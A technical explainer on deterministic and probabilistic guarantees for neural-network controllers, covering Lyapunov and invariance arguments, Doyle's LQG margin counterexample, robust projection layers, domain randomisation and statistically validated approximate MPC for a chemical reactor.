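# Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees for learned neural controllers

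## What a guarantee about a controller says

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a physical system and chooses an input to steer it. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. Control engineers have traditionally derived the rule that turns measurements into inputs from a mathematical model of the system. Over the past decade, many have trained neural networks to serve as the rule instead. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. A network can cope with systems that are hard to model by hand, but its behaviour in untested conditions is harder to establish because it has too many numerical weights for an engineer to check one by one.

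A guarantee is a proved statement about how the controller and the system behave together. Learned controllers have two main forms of guarantee. A deterministic robust guarantee covers every starting state and disturbance in sets the engineer specifies. A probabilistic guarantee quantifies how often a property holds when starting states and disturbances come from a specified distribution. A controller with a strong probabilistic guarantee can still fail under a small, steady disturbance.

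### The closed loop and its properties

Engineers call the physical system the plant and the rule that steers it the policy. In discrete time the plant obeys

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the state (a temperature and a concentration, say, or a position and a speed), u the input, w the disturbance and x⁺ the state one time step later. The policy π sets u = π(x). Putting the policy into the plant gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w), in which each acts on the other at every step. With w = 0 only the nominal model remains, and that is usually the model on which engineers train. The disturbance covers more than gusts and bumps: Schoellig and colleagues also count the error of the model itself as part of w.

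Constraints take the form g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step. They might cap a reactor's temperature or a motor's torque.

Stability concerns where the state goes in the long run. Take the target state to be x = 0 and let ‖x‖ be the distance from it. The target is stable if a small initial distance keeps all later distances small, and asymptotically stable if in addition

‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k)

for some function β that grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as the number of steps k increases. This usually holds only for starts near enough to the target. The region of attraction is the full set of starts that work, {x₀ : x_k → 0}.

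Following every trajectory forever is impossible, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function instead. This is an energy-like function V of the state with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 elsewhere, and V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in some set.

One check per state then replaces checking infinitely many steps per trajectory. The closed loop must also never leave the set on which V decreases, because the next state could otherwise land where the check no longer applies. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) include this condition in their version of the theorem in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It is usually met by choosing a set of the form {x : V(x) ≤ ρ} that lies wholly inside the checked area, since a state in it can only move to lower values of V.

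That remedy is an instance of invariance. A set S is robustly invariant if

x in S implies f(x, π(x), w) in S, for every w in W,

where W is the set of allowed disturbances. If S also lies within the constraints, the constraints hold at every future step. Meeting them at the present moment is much weaker: a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not yet hit anything.

Under a persistent disturbance the state generally cannot settle exactly on its target. Input-to-state stability is the property one can ask for instead:

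‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w_j‖ so far)

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The first term fades with time. The second does not, and it limits the lasting deviation. As *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) puts the consequence, a bounded disturbance leaves the state in a set whose size depends on the bound. For learned controllers the property tends to be local. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) studies networks that approximate model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step and applies the first planned input. Its proof that a set of the form {V(x) ≤ c} is robustly invariant goes through only for disturbances below a threshold that depends on V and c.

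### Two forms of guarantee, and where the probability comes from

| | Deterministic robust guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For all starts in X and all disturbances in W, the property holds | With probability at least 1 − ε under distribution D, the property holds; the confidence in this is 1 − δ |
| What the engineer needs | A model of the plant with a bound on its error, and the sets X and W | Independent test runs drawn from D |
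| One failure under the stated conditions | Refutes the guarantee | Is compatible with the guarantee |
| What voids it | A start outside X or a disturbance outside W | Any change in D, even within the range already sampled |

The second row explains much of the appeal of the probabilistic form. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes verification schemes that treat the learned controller as a black box and need only simulated runs from sampled starting states, while worst-case methods require known dynamics or extra regularity conditions. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank constraints that always hold as the highest level of safety, followed by constraints that hold with probability p. Most training works at their lowest level, which only encourages constraint satisfaction.

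When every test run succeeds, an engineer can derive a probabilistic guarantee from the number of runs. If the policy's failure probability were above ε, N independent runs would all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. If that number is at most δ, an engineer who has seen N successes can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε. For example, a thousand successes give an ε of about 0.69% at 99.9% confidence. When some runs fail, the engineer can compute the bound from the binomial distribution or from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but looser.

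This statement involves two probabilities. Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, describe both for a spacecraft that lands under its own engines in uncertain gravity. Each simulated landing draws a random start, a random gravity parameter that stays fixed for the whole descent, and random noise along the way. The inner probability is the chance, over those draws, that a landing violates its limits. The outer probability, called the confidence, is the chance that the bound holds, over the batch of simulations used to compute it. With 600 simulated landings, they certify a violation probability of at most 4.9%. The design method alone, which relies on a simplified linear model, underestimated the violation rate by about a factor of two.

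*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) interprets confidence in the frequentist sense, meaning that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, the bound would be wrong in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Confidence is easily misread as the probability that this particular controller is safe. Raising it takes few extra runs, because the number of runs N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but doing so does not make failures rarer.

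Within the inner probability, random starts and random disturbances should also be treated separately. A failure rate of 1% may mean that every start fails once in a hundred tries, or that 1% of the starts fail every time, which is much worse for anyone who has to operate from those starts. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) separates the sources of chance with three nested probabilities, over the data, the state and the disturbance. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds the risk over a finite number of steps for any start in a given set, so only the disturbances and the data remain random. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) set a stronger requirement, that the state converge to a target region with probability 1 from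 each start. In these mixed forms, which fall between the two columns of the table, "for all starts" does not mean "for all disturbances".

Many validation studies randomise everything together. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026), one random vector determines the entire outcome of each closed-loop experiment, and the validation uses 150,000 such experiments. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) includes the initial conditions in the random draw, so its guarantee is that a new initial condition from the same distribution belongs to the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee does not identify which initial conditions belong. The paper also notes that when engineers select one controller from several and track several performance measures,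 its bound holds for each measure separately, but not necessarily for all of them in the same run.

### Why training supplies neither

Training adjusts the weights θ of a network to make an average small,

(1/N) · Σ loss(x_i, π_θ(x_i)),

over N sampled states or runs. A low average is compatible with a tiny error everywhere and with a large error at one state in a thousand. It is no statement about all states. It is not a probabilistic guarantee either, since the engineer chose the weights to suit those very samples, and the simple calculation for successful test runs requires fresh ones.

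A network that imitates MPC can also have a low training loss and still behave poorly in closed loop. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, note that the regression error, the difference between the network's control input and the one MPC would have chosen, can grow over time once the network is in control. Each slightly wrong input shifts the state at which the network must act next. Their classification of methods therefore does not count the standard check on a held-out test set as validation that provides a guarantee. The check measures errors at separate states, so it cannot establish stability, which is a property of whole trajectories.

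Reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error against a reward, does work with whole trajectories. But its objective is the expected reward, and Ansaripour and colleagues point out that maximising it gives no assurance of safety. Safety usually enters as a price. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning uses such soft constraints, whose main advantage is that they need no explicit model of the plant. The optimiser then minimises something like

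cost + λ · (size of the violation)

and the weight λ sets the rate of exchange. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 units of cost on every run and causes a violation with a penalty of 100 on 1% of runs. The expected penalty is 1, so the shortcut wins. Some methods cap the expected total of violations instead of pricing them, and a cap on an average also leaves room for individual violations.

Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex optimisation problems, a linear penalty with a large enough weight gives the same solution as hard constraints, whenever one exists. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this result does not apply. Even a perfect minimum on the nominal model does not establish what happens when w is not zero.

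### One plant, worked through

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to see all of this. Let

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1.

Without control, the state grows by a fifth at each step. The policy is u = −1.2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. On the nominal model, this policy makes the next state as small as possible, so further training on that objective could not improve it. Initial states are drawn uniformly from the interval from −4.9 to 4.9.

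First take w = 0. If |x| ≤ 5/6, the policy cancels the state completely and x⁺ = 0. For larger positive x the input sits at its limit and x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which rearranges to

5 − x⁺ = 1.2 · (5 − x).

The gap between the state and 5 therefore widens by a fifth each step until the state drops below 5/6, and one step later the state is zero. From 4.9, reaching zero takes 22 steps. Negative starting states behave symmetrically. The region of attraction is |x| < 5, because at 5 the full input just offsets the growth. V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function in this region. When |x| is above 5/6, V falls by 1 − 0.2|x| per step, which is 0.2 at x = 4 and only 0.02 at x = 4.9.

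Every start in the interval converges, so the true failure probability is zero. An engineer who tests a thousand starts sees a thousand successes and can correctly claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.69%.

Now let w = 0.2 at every step, a fifth of the maximum input. For x above 5/6 the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8, and the tipping point moves from 5 to 4. A start at 4.9 goes to 5.08, then to about 5.30, and keeps accelerating. All starts above 4 diverge, which is 0.9 of the 9.8-wide range, or 9.2%. Starts below 4 settle at 0.2, slightly off target. Negative starts still converge because the disturbance pushes them towards zero. If an adversary could choose the sign of w for each start, starts at both ends of the range would diverge, 18.4% in total.

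A random disturbance of the same size does far less damage. Let w take a fresh value at each step, uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. Solving the recursion shows that a positive start x₀ diverges exactly when

w₀/1.2 + w₁/1.2² + w₂/1.2³ + … > 5 − x₀.

The left side reaches 1 only if every push is at full strength in the same direction. Independent pushes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.17. With independent pushes, about one in a thousand runs starting at 4.5 diverges, whereas with the constant push they all do.

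| Disturbance, always within ±0.2 | Share of starts that diverge |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Fresh and uniform at each step | about 0.6% |
| Constant at +0.2 | 9.2% |
| Constant, sign chosen against each start | 18.4% |

The thousand successful tests are still valid evidence for the first row but are not evidence about the others, because the conditions sampled in testing differ from those met in use. This difference is called distribution shift. Adding random disturbances to the tests would not have solved the problem. Sampling w uniformly would have estimated the second row but not the last two, even though the disturbances in all these rows satisfy the same bound.

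Restricting the starts to |x| ≤ 4 gives a statement that covers every row, because this set is robustly invariant for |w| ≤ 0.2. If |x| ≤ 5/6, the policy cancels the state and x⁺ = w, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.2. If x lies between 5/6 and 4, then x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 + w, which is at least −0.2 and at most 4.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 4. The negative side follows by symmetry. Each step therefore ends inside the set, so the state never leaves it under any sequence of disturbances with |w| ≤ 0.2.

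A general theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial gives the same number. In its terms, V(x) = |x| satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + |w|

on |x| ≤ 4 with κ = 0.05, and the set is invariant if the disturbance bound divided by κ does not exceed 4. Here 0.2/0.05 is exactly 4. Any start strictly inside the set also ends up within 0.2 of the target and stays there, which is the lasting deviation that input-to-state stability allows. A start at exactly 4 may stay at 4 forever under a constant push, so invariance by itself does not imply convergence.

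For a general disturbance bound b of at most 5/6, the same calculation gives the set |x| ≤ 5(1 − b). With a larger b, a single disturbance could move the state from the target out of that set. The whole tested interval is therefore safe only if b is at most 0.02, a fiftieth of the maximum input. Retraining cannot raise this limit. For example, when x exceeds 4 and w = 0.2, even the strongest allowed input, u = −1, gives x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8, which is larger than x. The engineer has to find a stronger actuator, reduce the disturbance or accept a narrower range of starting states.

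## Controllers that are optimal on average and have no robustness margin

The one-dimensional plant in the previous section diverged because its actuator was too weak for the disturbance. A controller with unlimited input, exact knowledge of the noise statistics and the lowest achievable average cost can also lose stability when the plant differs from its model by about one per cent. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved this for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the standard theory of optimal control with noisy sensors, which therefore has no guaranteed stability margin.

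### LQG control and the gain margin

The three parts of the name describe the problem. The plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In continuous time, with ẋ for the rate of change of the state,

ẋ = Ax + Bu + process noise, y = Cx + sensor noise.

The controller receives only the measurement y and must minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort. The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects its state estimate x̂ with each measurement. A fixed linear rule then computes the input from x̂ as if it were the true state. Engineers can design the two parts separately, and the combination is still optimal.

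Suppose the actuator delivers m·u when the controller outputs u. The model assumes m = 1, but a worn motor or a low battery changes the value. The gain margin is the range of m around 1 over which the closed loop remains stable. When sensors measure the whole state exactly, no filter is necessary, and the optimal controller (the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR) keeps the loop stable for every m above one half in a plant with one input. Control engineers knew this guarantee well by 1978, when Doyle asked whether any part of it survives if a filter has to estimate the state.

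### Doyle's two-state example

The plant in his counterexample is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

where the process noise w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². For m = 1 the optimal input is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter adds the correction d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of both estimates, with

f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

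Plant and filter together have four states. Their motion dies out only if all roots of a fourth-degree polynomial have negative real parts, which requires every coefficient of that polynomial to be positive. Only two coefficients depend on m, and they give the conditions

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0
1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

For q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10. The conditions become 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so 0.92 < m < 1.01. They are necessary but not sufficient for stability. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, which is both, raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one at 1.01. An actuator just over 1% too strong therefore destabilises the optimal controller. At 2% too strong, deviations double about every 16 time units.

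At the upper limit, m = 1.01, and with no noise, the closed loop can stand still far from its target, at x₁ = 101 and x₂ = −101. The filter's estimates are then 100 and −110, so the controller outputs u = 10 · (110 − 100) = 100. The actuator delivers 101, which exactly balances x₂. The filter's estimates also stay constant, because its model uses an input of 100 instead of 101 and the measured error of 1 in x₁ makes up the difference. With a slightly larger m, this balance is lost and the state diverges.

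Raising q and σ lowers the upper limit on the gain, which is 1.0009 at q = σ = 1,000 and approaches 1 as they grow. Doyle remarked that engineers often made these changes, putting less weight on control effort or assuming more process noise, in the hope of a less sensitive design. Lowering q and σ helps only a little. Both f and d always exceed 4, so the upper limit stays below 1 + 1/16, an excess gain of 6.25%, for any q and σ.

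Other changes restore the margin. With exact measurements of both states, the same feedback u = −10(x₁ + x₂) is stable for every m above 0.2. Doyle also suggested giving up some optimality by designing the filter for fictitious noise. If the engineer designs it as though strong noise (σ = 10⁶) entered only where the input does, and leaves q at 60, the loop is stable for 0.27 < m < 3.14. This controller necessarily has a higher average cost under the original noise. An LQG controller can therefore be robust, but its optimality does not guarantee a margin, and Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

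### What a learner inherits

LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the policy receives noisy measurements and the reward is the negative of the cost. The optimum does not depend on the search method, so a learner that reaches the lowest average cost on Doyle's nominal model has found a controller that behaves as his does, including at m = 1.02.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) carried out this search in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They converted the plant to discrete time with a step of 0.1 seconds, set q and σ to 1,000, and used a policy with four adjustable parameters and no access to the model. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random starting points. They computed the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations, so sampling error cannot explain the result. The best policy had a cost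 8.3% above the optimum and was stable for m between 0.963 and 1.011, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for the optimal controller. Training the policy all the way to the optimum would therefore have reduced the excess gain it tolerated from about 1.1% to 0.07%.

As with the one-dimensional plant, tests on the nominal model cannot reveal this weakness. Training with more process noise does not help either. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the margins in Doyle's example shrink as the process noise grows, which also follows from Doyle's formulas, since d increases with σ. Process noise enters the loop regardless of what the controller does, but a gain error multiplies the control input, so it distorts the controller's response to the error by the same factor.

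Multiplying the policy's input by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training did improve the margin. As b rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the margin grew, but so did the cost on the nominal model. In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, average cost alone was a poor guide to the margin. The 25 policies trained without perturbations all had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, but the gain increase that each was guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. These policies had too few internal states to reproduce the LQG controller, so a policy can be fragile without matching that exact solution, and some near-optimal policies avoid fragility by chance.

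### Projecting a network's output onto robust inputs

Random perturbations in training improve the margin but prove nothing about it. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, build the proof into the policy. They assume a plant of the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where the matrices are known and w may be anything within the bound. A gain error of at most ε fits this form, with G = B, C = 0 and D = ε. The bound shrinks to zero as the state and input do, which is why the policy can bring the state all the way to the target.

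The method starts from classical robust control. A solver for matrix inequalities finds a linear controller u = Kx and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx that decreases at least at the rate αV for every allowed w. (Other methods learn the Lyapunov function as a second network.) Donti and colleagues keep V and drop the requirement that the controller be linear. At each state, the set of acceptable inputs is

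C(x) = {u : V̇ ≤ −αV for every allowed w}.

The largest possible V̇ has a closed form, so the condition becomes

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖ · ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −α xᵀPx.

This set is convex, and it is never empty because it contains Kx. The policy computes a network output û and applies the input in C(x) nearest to û, which is û itself if û is already in C(x).

A plant with one state illustrates the projection. Let ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and α = 1. For positive x, the worst disturbance is w = 0.5x, and the condition reduces to u ≤ −2x. At x = 1, a network output of −3 is left unchanged, while the projection changes −1.5 to −2. V therefore falls at least as fast as required, whatever the network's weights.

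Like a safety filter, the projection replaces unacceptable inputs, but it is also part of training. When D = 0, a single formula gives the nearest acceptable input; otherwise an iterative solver finds it. Derivatives pass through the projection either way, so the optimiser can adjust the network to work well with it. Every policy reached during training satisfies the same condition, so the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards.

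Donti and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five systems: two synthetic plants, a pole balanced on a cart, a planar quadrotor and a small electricity grid. They trained ordinary and projected networks both with a planner that was given the dynamics and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that was not. For the worst-case tests, they trained a separate network against each policy to maximise the loss by choosing w within the bound. Each cell below gives the average loss over 50 runs (lower is better), first under ordinary conditions and then under this adversary.

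| Plant | Ordinary, planner | Projected, planner | Ordinary, PPO | Projected, PPO | Robust linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 16 / unstable | 69 / 1,111 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 | 253 / 1,009 |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 15 / unstable | 69 / 1,855 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 | 199 / 1,900 |
| Cart-pole | 3.6 / unstable | 9.7 / 50.0 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 10.2 / 42.2 |
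| Quadrotor | 2.5 / 545.7 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 13.8 / 64.8 |
| Microgrid | 0.60 / unstable | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.73 / 0.99 |

The ordinary networks were unstable under the adversary in seven of ten cases and had large losses in the other three. The projected networks were stable in all ten. Under ordinary conditions, projection roughly quadrupled the planner's loss on the quadrotor and the synthetic plants, raised PPO's loss by 17% on the cart-pole and added almost no loss on the microgrid. In every case, the projected network still had a lower loss under these conditions than the robust linear controller with the same guarantee.

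In the microgrid row, the projected policies had losses under the adversary about eight and nine times that of the linear controller, although all three are provably stable. The condition on V makes the state converge but does not minimise the loss along the way. C(x) also has no actuator limit, so the nearest acceptable input may be more than a real motor can deliver. The adversary searches by gradient steps, so the true worst losses may be higher than those in the table.

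Donti and colleagues also tried robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against an opponent but provides no formal guarantees. It remained stable on the cart-pole, the quadrotor and the microgrid, where its worst-case loss of 2.17 was lower than that of either projected network. It was unstable on both synthetic plants.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that the experiments met only approximately. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, w is the error of a linear model, which has a known bound only near the target. To choose this region, Donti and colleagues ran an ordinary linear controller from 50 starting states and drew a box around the states it visited. They then fitted C and D on a grid of points inside the box, so the bound could fail between grid points. For the microgrid, they sampled C at random. The proof also assumes that the input changes continuously,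 but the simulated policies updated it every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds.

The projection also takes the true state as its input. It would therefore not repair Doyle's controller, which has only an estimate.

### Training on many plants instead of one

Most roboticists protect a policy against model error by domain randomisation, training it on many simulated plants with different parameters. Venkataraman and Seiler's random input factor is a simple case. Until recently, there was little theory of when domain randomisation works, but papers from 2025 and 2026 have begun to develop one for linear plants.

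The objective is still an average, but over plants θ as well as noise:

J(K) = average over θ of [long-run cost of u = Kx on plant θ].

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that this average, J(K), is infinite if K fails to stabilise a set of plants that has positive probability, because the long-run cost of an unstable linear loop is infinite. A finite J(K) therefore implies stability with probability 1 under the chosen distribution, a guarantee that averaging over noise on a single plant cannot provide. In practice, a computer averages over a finite sample of plants, so a finite result guarantees stability only for the sampled plants. Even the exact average gives no guarantee for plants outside the distribution.

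The same paper compares three ways to use N experiments on an unknown linear plant. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated plant as the true one. Robust control minimises the worst excess cost over an ellipsoid of plants that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the same ellipsoid. With plenty of data, the excess costs of certainty equivalence and domain randomisation fall at the best possible rate, while the proved bound for robust control is looser. With little data, robust control does better, since it can stabilise the plant from a coarse estimate. The guarantee for robust control combines the two forms defined earlier, because the proof covers every plant in the ellipsoid and the ellipsoid contains the true plant with a stated confidence.

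Gradient descent on K provably finds the minimum of J for a single plant. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, extend the proof to a sample of plants, provided that they are similar enough. The proof requires the plants' matrices to differ by at most 1/500,000, divided by further factors that are never below one, so the plants must be practically identical. The evidence for realistic variation is experimental. In simulation, training converged on pendulums whose mass and length each varied by 25% either way, and they found no failures due to differences between plants as long as one controller could stabilise all of them. On a physical rotary pendulum with roughly known parameters, the randomised controller also succeeded more often than an LQR controller that took the rough values as exact.

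Gradient descent needs a starting controller that stabilises every sampled plant, and finding one can be hard. One algorithm first scales down the matrices A and B of every plant until the controller K = 0 stabilises all of them. It then alternates between improving K and scaling the matrices up slightly, until they return to their original values.

Two 2026 papers improve the training procedure. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) draw new plants at every gradient step, as roboticists usually do. They prove that this method converges to a global optimum with suitable settings. The resulting controllers vary less between training runs than controllers trained on a fixed sample. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the sample average at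 every iteration and keeps the closed loop stable for every sampled plant, so an engineer can stop it at any time.

Sometimes no gain K is good enough. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of plants that no single static gain can stabilise, although one policy that also uses past states can. A small calculation shows the effect for an uncertain input gain. Let x⁺ = 1.5x + bu, where b is either 1 or 6. With u = −kx, the first value of b requires k between 0.5 and 2.5, and the second requires k between 0.08 and 0.42, so no k works for both. The policy

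u = −0.45 · (current state) − 0.15 · (previous state)

stabilises both plants. The paper proves that gradient descent converges for policies of this kind too, again for the average over a sample of plants.

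## A chemical reactor run by a network that imitates a predictive controller

LQG control and the linear methods built on it put no hard limits on the state or the input. A chemical reactor needs both kinds of limit, because its coolant valve can open only so far and its temperature must stay within a range. MPC can include these limits in its optimisation problem, but solving that problem at every step takes time, so engineers train networks to reproduce the solver's answers. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues warn that such a network loses the guarantees of MPC unless its designers take steps to preserve them.

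Two papers take such steps for a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel where chemicals continuously flow in, mix and react. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) tests the trained network on random trajectories and obtains a probabilistic guarantee. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the random tests with training data dense enough to bound the network's error everywhere, and aims for a deterministic guarantee.

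### A plan with room for input errors

The 2018 reactor has two states, reactant concentration and temperature, both in scaled units. The input is the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. The reaction releases heat and runs faster when hot. The chosen operating point is unstable, so the reactor drifts away from it unless the controller keeps correcting the flow. Both states must stay within 0.2 of their target values.

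Let x and u be deviations from the operating point. Every 0.1 seconds, MPC measures the state x₀ and solves

minimise Σ (x_kᵀQx_k + u_kᵀRu_k) + x_NᵀPx_N, with the sum over k = 0, …, N − 1,
subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), the limits on every x_k and u_k, and x_N in X_f.

The plan covers N = 180 steps, or 18 seconds, of which the controller applies only u₀.

The terminal set X_f is a small region around the target. Inside it, a linear rule keeps the state in the region and brings it to the target. The controller can therefore always form a valid plan for the next step by dropping the first input of the current plan and appending one from the linear rule. The next optimal plan has a cost no higher than this one, so the optimal cost falls at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function.

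The argument assumes that the reactor receives exactly the planned input. If the input is off by d, the next state differs from the predicted one by up to λ|d|, for some constant λ, and the leftover plan starts from the wrong state. Hertneck and colleagues therefore design the MPC to withstand any input error of at most η per step. They tighten the limits inside the plan. At step k, the planned state and input may use only the fraction 1 − t_k of their ranges, with

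t_k = c · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

Here c is the effect of one error of size η, relative to the limits. The factor a is below 1 and gives the rate at which a corrective feedback rule shrinks a small gap between two trajectories.

At the next time step, the point that was k steps ahead is k − 1 steps ahead, so its limit loosens by t_k − t_{k−1} = c · a^(k−1). This equals the allowance for what remains of one input error after k − 1 steps of correction, so the rest of the old plan, with corrections added, meets the new limits. The same argument applies at each later step. For the reactor, c is 0.0022 and a is about 0.9956, so the tightening reaches 27% near the end of the plan, where planned states must stay within about 0.145 of the target instead of 0.2.

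Hertneck and colleagues prove that if the input error never exceeds η, the state stays within its limits and converges to a small set around the target. Switching to the linear rule inside X_f then brings the state to the target itself. They checked that the gaps shrink on a grid of states, so the proof also depends on the reactor behaving similarly between grid points.

They chose η = 0.0051, about a quarter of one per cent of the coolant range. A network can achieve an error this small. An earlier tightening method relied on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function's output changes with its input. On this reactor, that method would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹.

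### Testing the imitation along whole trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues generated training data by solving the MPC problem on a grid with a spacing of 0.00025, which gave 1.6 million pairs of state and input. They fitted a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 units to these data. The network computes an input in 3 milliseconds, while the solver takes 0.71 seconds.

For the MPC design, the network's imitation error is just another input error. Constraint satisfaction and stability therefore follow for any trajectory on which

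|π_network(x) − π_MPC(x)| ≤ η

at every state. To test this, Hertneck and colleagues draw a start uniformly from the feasible states and let the network control the simulated reactor until the state enters X_f. They also solve the MPC problem at every state along the way. The trajectory passes if the two inputs never differ by more than η. Errors at neighbouring states of one trajectory are related, but trajectories from independent starts are independent of each other, so each trajectory counts as a single result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

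Hoeffding's inequality turns these results into a guarantee. For p independent results between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and observed average m,

P(|m − μ| ≥ h) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ph²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for h gives

h = √(ln(2/δ) / (2p)).

With confidence 1 − δ, the true pass probability μ is then at least m − h. Hertneck and colleagues chose δ = 0.01 and ran 34,980 trajectories, and a fraction m = 0.9987 of them passed. Since ln 200 is about 5.30, the margin h is √(5.30/69,960) = 0.0087, and m − h = 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99. They conclude, with 99% confidence, that the closed loop is stable and satisfies its constraints with probability at least 99%. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

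About 45 trajectories failed the test. They may still have been stable, because staying below η is sufficient for stability but not necessary. But the simulated reactor has no randomness after the initial state is chosen, so if the network fails from some initial state, it fails from there every time.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trajectories than this result needs. It holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, including an even split of passes and failures, so it doesn't use the lower variance that occurs when nearly every trajectory passes. A margin of 0.01 at this confidence takes 26,492 trajectories, even if none fail. An exact binomial calculation can show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of trajectories pass, using only 662 trajectories with at most one failure. Applied to 45 failures in 34,980 trajectories, the same calculation bounds the failure probability at about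 0.18% instead of 1%.

### Adding trajectories until the test passes

Both calculations assume that the engineer fixed the number of trajectories in advance, but the 2018 procedure adds trajectories and checks again if m − h falls short of 0.99, up to some maximum. If the network still has not passed, the engineer retrains it and starts over.

Each check can be misleading with probability up to δ, and the probability that at least one of many is misleading can be higher. Stopping at the first favourable result makes that result more likely to be a lucky fluctuation. Judging from the reported numbers, this stopping rule seems to have determined the sample size. At a pass rate of 0.9987, the bound reaches 0.99 at about 35,000 trajectories but not at 34,000.

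The standard repair is to divide δ among the checks, for example by giving a check after k trajectories the share δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to no more than δ however long the testing continues. With this correction, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a pass probability of only 97.9% after 34,980 trajectories. Chernoff's bound, which is tighter when failures are rare, limits the failure probability to about 0.32% with the same correction. The 99% claim therefore holds for this network, although the published argument does not establish it. Retrained networks would also need shares of δ, but this would change the result little because the bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm.

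Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, avoid the problem by fixing the policy and the number of test runs in advance. They plot their bounds against the sample size and note that each bound holds at its own sample size, not for all sizes at once.

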